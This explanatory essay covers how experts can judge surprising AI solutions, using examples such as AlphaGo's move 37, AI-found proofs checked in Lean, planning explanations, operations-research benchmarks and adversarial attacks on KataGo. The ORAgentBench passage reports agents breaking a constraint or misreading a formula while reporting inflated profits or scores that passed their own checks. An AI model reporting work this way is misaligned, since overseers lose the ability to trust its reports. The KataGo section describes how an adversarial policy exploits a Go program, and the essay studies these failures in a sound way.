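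Real observers would also be harder to diagnose. A person may know that taxis need fuel but fail to work out that this tank won't last. Removing the fuel condition would still produce the route this person expected, so the explainer would tell them that taxis need fuel, which they already knew.

Retraining produces a new agent, which might take the expected route for reasons unrelated to the transform. If the original taxi's detour was a quirk of its training, a new taxi might drive straight to the passenger even without the transform. Training a second agent in the unchanged environment would be a useful check.

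### Other ways to start from an expectation

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) points out that most "what if" explanations for Markov decision processes change the agent's policy but not the problem. An early example is *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), which compares the expected results of the learned policy with those of a policy the user proposes.

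*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user propose the alternative in ordinary language. The test case is a simulated plant where an agent controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. An engineer can ask what would have happened with a different pump voltage, a more conservative controller or a simple on-off rule, and language models translate the request into a simulation. The more conservative controller moves each setting only part of the way towards the one the agent chose. If the last setting was 4 volts and the agent chose 8, the pump might go to 6. The engineer sees what the alternative leads to, but still has to work out which of their own beliefs was wrong.

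Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use a method closer to the transform approach. It also starts from the action the user expected, but it changes the situation and keeps the rules. One network predicts where the expected action would have led. A second network, trained on the agent's experience in reverse order, works backwards from that prediction to a situation in which the agent would have chosen the action. For the taxi, the result might be a picture of the same street, but with the taxi's tank full. The method requires no retraining for each question.

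They tested the pictures on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game world with odd ingredients such as lava. Participants had to identify what someone had tampered with, choosing among 16 combinations of object and change. Seeing what the agent had expected significantly improved their understanding. The comparison group saw the video and snapshots but no explanation, so the study doesn't show that the pictures work better than another method of explanation. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent to depend on one fixed layout, which probably made its expectations unusually clear.

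Some surprises come from a pattern of decisions rather than any single one. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each choice may be fine by itself, and only the pattern needs explaining. They propose expressing such a pattern as a number computed from the policy, so that the user can ask why that number is high. They describe how existing methods could be used to answer that question, but have not yet built one that does.

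Referring to what the observer already knows can also make an explanation harder to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, had participants memorise a simple rule that a character called Alice used to move through a maze. Participants then predicted an agent's moves using either a full decision tree or a contrastive one, labelled "same as Alice" wherever the agent's policy matched hers. The full trees were generally more effective when they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were larger. Recalling one policy to understand another takes effort, though perhaps less for an expert whose own habits are the reference.

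### Questions about the agent's habits and priorities

An observer may have no particular alternative in mind and want to know what the agent does when it matters. A *policy summary* shows this through a small selection of episodes. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the *Q-value* Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of its expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS as measuring a state's importance by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. If a taxi is low on fuel, and the Q-values are 15 for turning into a station and −10 for driving past it, the importance is 25. On an open road with a full tank, the values might be 15 and 14, giving an importance of 1. The summary shows the most important states and the moments just before and after each, and a variant avoids showing several similar scenes.

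Such a summary can help someone decide where to rely on the agent, but it may miss the behaviour that surprised them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that separate summaries of two agents can show only situations where both act alike. Similarly, a summary of one agent could show only situations where it acts as the observer expects. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is designed to avoid this by choosing demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the agent's reward.

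*Reward decomposition* shows what an agent expects to gain from one action compared with another. The designer splits the reward into named parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) subtract one action's values from the other's to get a list of advantages and disadvantages. They pick the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages combined.

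Suppose going to the fuel station first is better by 12 for avoiding an empty tank and by 1 for tolls, but worse by 4 for time and by 2 for the price of fuel. The disadvantages add up to 6, so avoiding an empty tank is enough to justify the choice by itself. From this, the observer can see what the agent is trading off, which is especially useful when the two disagree about goals. But an observer who has never heard of the fuel condition won't learn why the tank matters.

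The named parts can also show that the mistake is the agent's rather than the observer's. In one of Juozapaitis and colleagues' tests, an agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its training method had valued each part of the reward as if that part alone would decide all later moves. The agent therefore expected to collect both the treasure and some gold elsewhere if it stayed in the game, whereas taking the treasure would end the game at once. It collected neither. An observer who thought the agent should take the treasure would have been right. Finkelstein and colleagues assume that the actor maximises its reward, so their explainer would have looked for something this observer didn't know.

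## How can an expert tell a good unusual solution from a mistake?

An expert needs something other than surprise to tell a good unusual solution from a mistake. The agent that kept walking into a wall below a treasure and the planner that sends a driver around a street fair both look wrong, but only the planner is right.

### Unusual and good are separate measurements

*InnoGym* defines its two scores as follows. V(s) is the performance of solution s, and D(s, h) is the distance between s and another solution h. The *performance gain* compares s with the best solution anyone knows, and the *novelty* is the distance from s to the nearest known solution:

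G(s) = V(s) − max V(h)

N(s) = min D(s, h)

Both the maximum and the minimum run over all known solutions h. A solution that breaks the task's rules gets a novelty of zero, since otherwise nonsense would score highest. In the benchmark, a test program measures performance, but an AI judge estimates the distance by comparing the methods, so the novelty score is less objective than the performance score.

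Suppose the fastest route that local drivers know takes 25 minutes today, and V is the travel time with a minus sign.

| Suggested route | Minutes | Gain | Novelty | *InnoGym*'s term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour through the small town | 14 | +11 | High | Breakthrough innovation |
| Main road with one short cut | 20 | +5 | Low | Performance innovation |
| An unfamiliar road of equal speed | 25 | 0 | High | Conceptual innovation |
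| The long way round | 40 | −15 | High | Unsuccessful exploration |

An atypical solution has high novelty and a gain that is positive or close to zero, like the small-town detour or the unfamiliar road. The long way round looks just as odd to a driver, who can see at once that a route is novel but has to find out its gain.

Atypicality also depends on whose solutions are used for comparison. Experts may know a solution and still never choose it, so for an expert observer the relevant comparison is with what experts would do, a smaller set than everything in the literature. If the list of known solutions is incomplete, a solution will be rated as more novel than it is. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts how OpenAI announced in October 2025 that a model had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. Within days, the mathematician who maintains the list pointed out that the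 model had found solutions already in print.

*InnoGym* tested agents that ran on 2025 models such as DeepSeek-v3.1. The agents sometimes took novel approaches, but these were rarely robust enough to improve on the best known results. An expert watching those agents would have been right to treat an unusual method as a warning sign.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth row from the edge, in a mostly open area on the right side of the board.

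Players normally work closer to the edge at that stage, where territory is easier to enclose, and a stone on the fifth row seems to give the opponent the space beneath it. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, found it odd at first and then beautiful. He later wrote on Google Arts & Culture that it went against "all conventional teaching" and that no experienced player would have made it. Lee thought for 15 minutes before replying, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). Each player had two hours before overtime.

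AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and combining the outputs of two neural networks. The policy network had learned from thousands of expert games which moves people tend to play, and it directed the search towards promising ones. The value network predicted the winner from a position, according to Google DeepMind.

AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37. That estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. AlphaGo chose the move because its search ranked it above more usual ones, not because training had made it look normal. The estimate and the search ranking together separate novelty from gain, much as *InnoGym* does, but neither gives a reason that a Go player could use. AlphaGo's developers could not offer a reason in advance either. One of them, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee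 Sedol*, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo won the game and took a 2–0 lead. Lee said the move had changed his view that AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Fan Hui called the move a moment of inspiration. Experts had gone from suspecting an error to admiring the move, but neither player's remark explains what the stone did for Black's position.

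### What a result or a comparison can establish

A good outcome is the simplest reason to accept a strange decision, but AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the move was good. A player can win a game of Go despite a bad move, and AlphaGo had already done so. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* points out that the version that beat Fan Hui 5–0 made mistakes by the standards of today's stronger programs. It also played solid, conservative moves that modern tools rate as inefficient but that looked familiar to observers at the time.

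An outcome is better evidence when the decision leads to it directly, or when the same kind of decision succeeds many times. Even then, it may not show the expert whether the usual choice would have been better. A driver who takes a detour and gets home in 14 minutes still doesn't know how long the main road would have taken.

In a *played-out comparison*, the system follows its own choice and the expert's choice far enough ahead for the expert to judge both results. This would suit a chess player who wonders why AlphaZero moved its queen back to c1 when most players would continue the attack with a rook. If the continuations are fair to both sides, the comparison shows that the system's choice is better than the expert's. It doesn't cover other alternatives, and it depends on the estimate at the end of each line. If a program gives Black a 54% chance of winning after the unusual move and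 52% after the expected one, but its estimates are often wrong by three percentage points, the comparison doesn't show which move is better.

*Refuting each alternative* can establish the stronger claim that a choice is the best available, but the number of positions to check grows quickly. At move 37, with 36 stones on the board and no captures, Black had 325 empty points to choose from. That leaves 324 alternatives, and counting a White reply at each remaining empty point gives 104,976 positions. An expert takes only a handful of these moves seriously, so refuting that handful may be enough to persuade them. But showing why other moves fail doesn't necessarily explain why this one works.

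### An independent check

Another way to tell is to compare the solution's answer with one that someone else has worked out separately. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each answer was easy to verify but hard to guess, and a typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers wherever they could, because two correct formulas can look quite different.

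At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. Consultation with the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. The remaining problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five agents solved it.

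When two separate calculations produce the same unguessable number, the number is very likely right. The agreement doesn't explain the physics, and when the numbers differ, it takes further work to find out which calculation went wrong. Here the specialists could do that work because they knew the methods, but an observer with only the two final numbers could not have.

The check also relied on disagreements to prompt a closer look. If Astra and a specialist had made the same error, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

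This matters more when the second opinion comes from another AI system. One problem concerned a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper had solved a similar problem in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's formulas without making the changes the problem required. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all computed lengths where they needed areas. Systems that have learned from the same literature can make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

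### A proof that a machine has checked

Some claims cannot be checked by testing outcomes. One example is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, proposed in 1999, is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

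Researchers believe conjectures of this kind partly because so many people have failed to find a fast algorithm. Computational Complexity's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists such failures first among the reasons for believing three related conjectures, but adds that the failures are not mathematical evidence.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation, an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

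2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. This contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic also released a refutation. Nobody could confirm either refutation by timing the algorithm. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's version is faster than trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

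OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a mathematical argument. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen likewise presumes that an AI proof of one of his favourite open problems is correct, partly because there is supposedly a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. He could already see that it started where his 2016 paper had stopped.

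A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person still has to confirm that the file adds no assumptions of its own, that it contains no placeholder where a step should be, and that the formal statement is the conjecture in the title. OpenAI's Lean proof, for example, has a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's stronger bound.

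Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible bounds to make the argument easier to follow. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained proof a month later, in an 18-page paper. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches and formalise sketches, but say the main ideas were their own.

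### Knowing that it is right and knowing why

Experts wrote simpler proofs even after the Lean proof had settled the matter. Knowing why a result holds helps them see how far it extends, which a certificate alone doesn't show. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm gives nothing new for well-known problems such as Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If the translation turned 1,000 numbers into a million variables, even an algorithm that divided the exponent by 100 would need about 2^10,000 steps, far more than the 2^1,000 needed to try every subset directly.

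Fortnow notes that results that assumed the false hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. Someone who knew only that the hypothesis was false might have concluded that all these results were wrong. They might also have expected fast algorithms for all such problems.

The gap between the two kinds of knowledge is much wider for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes it as around 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had checked the proof, and other mathematicians had run it independently. They used several checking programs, in case one had a bug, and confirmed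 that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

Alpöge released no readable paper with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

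People disagree about how much this matters. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody has read through are not a proof. But their argument is about what counts as a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Yates points out that hundreds of earlier theorems assumed the hypothesis, and all of them now hold. The certificate is enough for someone who wants to use the theorem, but anyone hoping to apply the same method to another problem needs to know why it works, and so far there is very little to explain that.

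Go players faced a similar problem after move 37. A player can know that the move was good in that game without knowing when to put a stone on the fifth row again.

Finding the reason takes expert time, which is now scarce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026). Three weeks later, when the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that experts were still struggling to digest the earlier results. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining and refining proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

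Experts can come to understand an AI's unusual solution when they put in the time. By 19 October, mathematicians had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). For an earlier result in the same area, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study Claude's argument while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. This division of labour seems sensible because neither task has to wait for the other.

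### Two possible errors

An expert can reject a good unusual solution or accept a bad one. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the first error. Physicists re-examined 308 cases in which six physics benchmarks had apparently counted an answer as wrong. Only 19 (6%) were genuine errors by the model. In 95 cases (31%), the answer was correct and the grading program had rejected it. The other 194 (63%) involved a faulty question or reference solution, so the verdict was unsound whether or not the model was right.

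The grading program gave no credit to an answer of P/(3√6) for the tension in a rope, even though this equals the reference solution, √6P/18. Another question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

These percentages are shares of the rejected answers, so we can't use them to work out what share of all good answers were rejected. Software also did much of the rejecting. Still, the percentages show that experts' reference solutions contain enough errors to make a disagreement worth investigating.

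The audit gives no corresponding rate for wrongful acceptance. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt wrong, so they would not have seen any wrong answers it had accepted. The scores in *TheoPhysEval* set an upper limit on how many wrong answers someone who accepts everything would accept. With web access, that limit is one out of 50 for Astra, four for Claude Opus 5.5, 16 for Gemini, 23 for DeepSeek and 29 for GLM. The true numbers are somewhat lower because some failures produced no answer. The scores also don't show how many of the errors an attentive expert would have caught.

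How an expert should treat a disagreement therefore depends heavily on the system's record. Suppose an expert is wrong on 10% of problems and a system on 2%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time. If the system is instead wrong on 58% of problems, which is GLM's failure rate here, it is right in only about 7% of disagreements. Real errors are probably not independent, since hard problems are hard for everyone, but the difference is large enough to remain after a substantial correction for this.

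The expert's sense of what is possible is a less reliable guide. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

A familiar-looking answer can also be a mistake. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that stronger models usually apply the right physics but sometimes give a well-known textbook result instead of the one the question asks for. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, on all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192. Each time, the model added their reciprocals instead and answered about 0.09, an error that an expert who checked only the physics would have missed.

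## What should an explanation say when the system misses a solution the expert knows?

Suppose the driver in the detour example knows a lane behind the station that would get them home in 11 minutes today, three minutes faster than the planner's detour. The planner can explain that a street fair has blocked the main road, but that doesn't tell the driver why it didn't use the lane. The right response depends on why the planner left the lane out, and sometimes it is to change the route.

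### Testing the expert's solution

The explanation compares the system's solution with the expert's, which serves as the foil. If the expert gives a complete plan, the system can check each step and add up the costs. Experts more often give an outline, such as "go by the lane". *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question like "why not go by the lane?" into extra constraints on the planning problem, and the planner then looks for a plan that satisfies them.

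**The foil fails.** *Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes two ways an action can be unusable. Its condition may not hold now, for example because a bollard blocks the lane. Or the action may be possible now but prevent the system from reaching the goal later, as when an electric car takes the hilly lane and runs out of charge before it gets home. The first is easy to explain by naming the unmet condition. To explain the second, the system has to identify the later step that becomes impossible.

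*The foil is valid but worse.* The lane is open but takes 18 minutes because of school traffic. The explanation should give the total time for each route and the main reason for the difference. If the expert gave only an outline, the result also depends on the system's search, because the planner compares its own route with the best route it found through the lane, and the driver may know a better one.

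*The foil is as good or better.* The lane takes 11 minutes, so the driver is right and the planner should switch to it. The planner should also identify what it had missed, so that the driver can judge whether the same fault affects other routes. If the lane and the detour take equally long, the planner might as well recommend the lane, because the driver already expects it.

### Why some methods can never find a better foil

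Model reconciliation, which corrects the observer's model to match the system's, cannot produce this last correction. It assumes that the system's task model S is right and that the system's plan π is optimal in S. For any foil f that works in S, it follows that

C(π, S) = C\*(S) ≤ C(f, S).

The foil can at best tie with the system's plan. If the planner's map is missing a lane the driver knows, the foil fails in S, and the system will tell the driver that the lane doesn't exist. If the driver believes this, their own map becomes less accurate.

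Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, make the stronger assumption that the user's model is a simplified version of the system's, with some facts left out. Leaving out facts can make more plans look possible but never fewer, so if a plan works only in the user's model, the method attributes the difference to something the user doesn't know. The assumption is reasonable for a newcomer to the task, but it excludes the driver who knows the lane.

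*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be. It tests AI agents on 107 tasks in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like routes, rosters and production. In one task, the agent had to allocate 20 customer orders among industrial 3D printers and give every order a minimum share of the parts requested. GPT-5.4 applied the minimum only to orders it chose to accept. It dropped three orders and reported a profit of 12,306, and its plan passed all of its own checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the rule and made a profit of 11,688.

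If an expert had proposed DeepSeek's plan as a foil, GPT-5.4's model would have scored it 618 worse, and the explanation would have been a clear argument for a plan that breaks the rules.

A fair test therefore needs evidence from outside S, such as a trial drive or a separate program that scores both plans. The exception is when S is right but the system stopped searching too early. The better foil then has a lower cost in S, so the system can detect its mistake as soon as someone suggests the foil.

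### Six causes and their signs

The test shows whether the system missed something but not why. The table lists six possible causes, with a rough sign for each.

| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration in training | A learned planner has hardly ever tried the lane | Its estimate for the lane improves once it has to try it |
| Situation absent from training | The training data include no street fairs | It misses good routes on unusual days but not on ordinary ones |
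| Missing feature | The planner can't tell a paved lane from a muddy one | It treats alike two cases that the expert easily tells apart |
| Limited search | The planner stops after comparing 50 routes | More computing time, or a start from the expert's route, changes its answer |
| Different objective | The planner minimises fuel, not time | Both sides agree on what each route involves but rank the routes differently |
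| Constraint unknown to the expert | The council closed the lane this morning | The foil fails at one step, and someone can confirm why |

In the last case, the expert needs correcting. If the system and the expert use different objectives, neither has necessarily made a mistake, but the system may have misread the objective it was given. If its reported score doesn't match an independent calculation, that is a sign of a misreading.

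In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.6 Plus had to choose cycling projects that would give residents better access to jobs and services. It reported a score of about 301 million, but the correct score for its plan was 205 million, below the reference solution's 216 million. The agent had misread how access declines with travel time, and it used the resulting faulty formula both to search for improvements and to check the final plan, so further searching would not have revealed the error.

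### When the system finds no plan at all

A system may report that a task is impossible when the expert knows how to do it. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues proposed in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010) that the system should then offer an *excuse*, a small change to the situation that would make a plan possible. In their example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. The excuse is that the robot could do it if the door were unlocked.

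An excuse can change facts about the starting situation or add objects to it. It can't drop a goal or change a fact that directly contributes to one, since otherwise "if the table were already tidy" would count as an excuse. An excuse is *acceptable* if no smaller part of the same change would be enough. For example, an excuse that moves two keys is not acceptable if moving just one of them would make the problem solvable.

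A *good* excuse must also trace the failure back far enough. Suppose the robot has to reach room 1, but the doors to rooms 1 and 2 are both locked and the key to each is behind the other door. "If door 1 were unlocked" is an acceptable excuse, but it doesn't explain why the robot can't unlock door 1 itself, which is because the key is locked in room 2. Two other excuses are that door 2 is unlocked and that the robot already has the key to door 2. Each explains the other, so Göbelbecker and colleagues count both as good. A *perfect* excuse is a good one whose changes have the lowest total weight, where each kind of change is assigned a weight.

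To find an excuse, their program gives an ordinary planner extra actions that change facts, which it can use only at the start of a plan. Each of these actions carries a high penalty, so the planner avoids them wherever it can. The researchers tested this on standard planning problems after deleting facts or objects from them. A fast search found excuses for most of the problems within seconds, although storage problems took longer and some exceeded the 30-minute limit. Finding the excuse with the lowest penalty could take much longer. On one delivery problem, the fast search found an excuse with a penalty of 5.5 in about one second, while the exact search took 29 minutes to find one with a penalty of 4.5.

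Excuses are particularly useful to an expert because they can expose an error in the system's model. The work grew out of a household robot project in which the camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. The excuse would then be something like "if there were a cup on the table", and a person who can see the cup knows that the robot's information is wrong. However, the method considers only changes to the starting situation, so it can't identify an action the engineers forgot to give the robot, such as unlocking a door. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge that adding an action may sometimes be the better change, but there are too many possible actions to search.

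Sreedharan and colleagues object that an excuse shows what would make the task possible but doesn't give an intuitive reason why it is impossible now. In their example, a user asks for one taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking service replies that the group needs two. A new city regulation limits each taxi to two passengers. Using their method, the service would explain that any solution must at some point have three passengers in the taxi, and that the regulation rules this out.

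The method first looks for the simplest version of the problem that is still impossible, which here must include the regulation. It then goes back to a slightly simpler version that has solutions and lists the subgoals they all share. The explanation names the first of these subgoals that the system can't reach in the impossible version, along with any facts the user was missing.

The user can also outline a solution, and the method then looks for the first subgoal that no plan fitting the outline can reach. This would help an expert too, even though the method assumes that the expert is wrong. If the planner reports that no car can get past the station, but the driver did so this morning, the driver has found the faulty part of the map.

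Sreedharan and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose among explanations in a dialogue about delivering a package. In the first test, 37 of 39 preferred an explanation based on the unreachable subgoal to a list of three failed plans. In a second test with 60 people, about three quarters wanted the subgoal mentioned, and 44% wanted it together with an example of a plan that fails. Both tests measured preferences, so they don't show which explanation people understood best or whether any of the explanations would help an expert find an error.

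The planner in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) answers "How can I make the task solvable?" by listing sets of goals, and the user must give up one of these sets. Göbelbecker and colleagues don't count dropping a goal as an excuse, but it may be the most useful answer for someone who has asked for too much. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so the user may need help choosing among them.

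### A weakness that Go players can see

Strong Go programs have a weakness that people can understand and exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that made 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

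One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. If a player had suggested saving the ring, a foil test based on these estimates would have shown almost no benefit from doing so.

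Going by the signs in the table, the main cause probably lies in what KataGo learned. KataGo and its opponents have the same objective and know the same rules. More search helps, but not enough. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo made a million search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games when it made ten million. At ten million steps, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

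From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

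- **More practice positions.** KataGo had continued this training, but a new attacker won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even at 65,536 search steps.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but the final attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.
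- **A different type of network.** The researchers replaced the part of the program that was designed to pick up local patterns with a vision transformer. An attacker adapted to this program won 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

Since the weakness survived the change of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from how these programs train. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never explore positions where it misjudges rings. They also conclude that the programs don't represent the ring as a feature. The attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a person, but a program that has learned to defend against one kind of ring may still lose to another. Both too little exploration and the missing feature therefore seem to contribute to the weakness.

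Correcting a system can be much harder than correcting a person, even when an expert knows exactly what the system is missing. People can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the attack, but they can't explain it to KataGo. Its developers have to convey the defense through training games, and KataGo has learned to handle those examples without learning the general idea.

### Known results in mathematics

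In some areas of mathematics, the foil is very easy to test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, writes programs that construct mathematical objects, scores the results automatically and develops the most promising programs further. The company reported that on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In the remaining cases, roughly 5%, mathematicians already had a better result.

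The automatic scorer can assess the mathematicians' construction and AlphaEvolve's in the same way, so comparing them doesn't depend on the system's own judgement. But the comparison doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve needed more time or lacked an idea. These figures record what one system missed in 2025. AI has advanced a great deal in mathematics since then, so they provide little evidence about the limits of AI today.

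### Agents and experts in operations research

For *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts supplied 31 tasks from paid industrial projects, along with solutions that the clients had accepted. Eleven AI models attempted each task five times. The share of attempts that satisfied every constraint ranged from 45% for Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6. When a model's plans satisfied the constraints, their average quality was between 97% and 101% of the experts'. We can't rank the models by these averages because they solved different sets of tasks, but broken constraints were clearly a much bigger problem than inefficient plans.

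Among the models run with the Claude Code agent software, Grok 4.6 had the best overall score, 87% of the experts' score when each failed attempt counted as zero. In a smaller comparison using Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%.

The experts more often divided a problem into parts (42% of tasks, against an average of 23% for the models) and used bounds or similar arguments to narrow the search (45% against 27%). The models more often listed every candidate and compared them (12% against 3%), which works on small problems but quickly becomes impractical on larger ones. These figures suggest what to look for when an agent misses a solution that an expert would find, though they don't prove that the experts' methods were better.

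The agents could also ask a simulated client about the business at any time. Depending on the model, they asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any code. Only 11% to 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem, compared with about 56% of the questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked after it had a first candidate solution, and about 71% of those Hy4 preview asked between completing a solution and passing its own checks. There were few late questions, and an agent that asks one has probably already identified a specific problem, which makes a fix easier to confirm. Even so, a client's knowledge seems especially useful once there is a plan to criticise.

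Li and colleagues tested whether written advice from experts would help. The best agent in their main comparison used GPT-5.4, which has since had several successors, and passed 35.5% of the tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. They ran it again, first without guidance and then with nine guides in which experts described methods for problems such as routing and scheduling.

With the guides, the reported pass rate rose from 17.7% to 21.5% on hard tasks, but fell from 39.0% to 36.2% on medium tasks and from 62.5% to 59.8% on easy ones. Each condition had only one run, so these rates should correspond to whole numbers of tasks, but the new ones don't. The results for individual tasks are therefore better evidence. The agent passed eight tasks it had previously failed and failed twelve it had previously passed, though with only one run per condition, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

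In one task where the guides helped, the unaided agent considered 912 combinations of patterns and shifts and ended with a solution that could have been up to 13.2% worse than the best. With the guides, it discarded inferior patterns, kept 184 and solved the smaller problem exactly in 8.4 seconds. Its quality score rose from 0.07 to 0.75 out of 1. In a packing task, the agent produced no solution without the guides but placed all 38 items with them.

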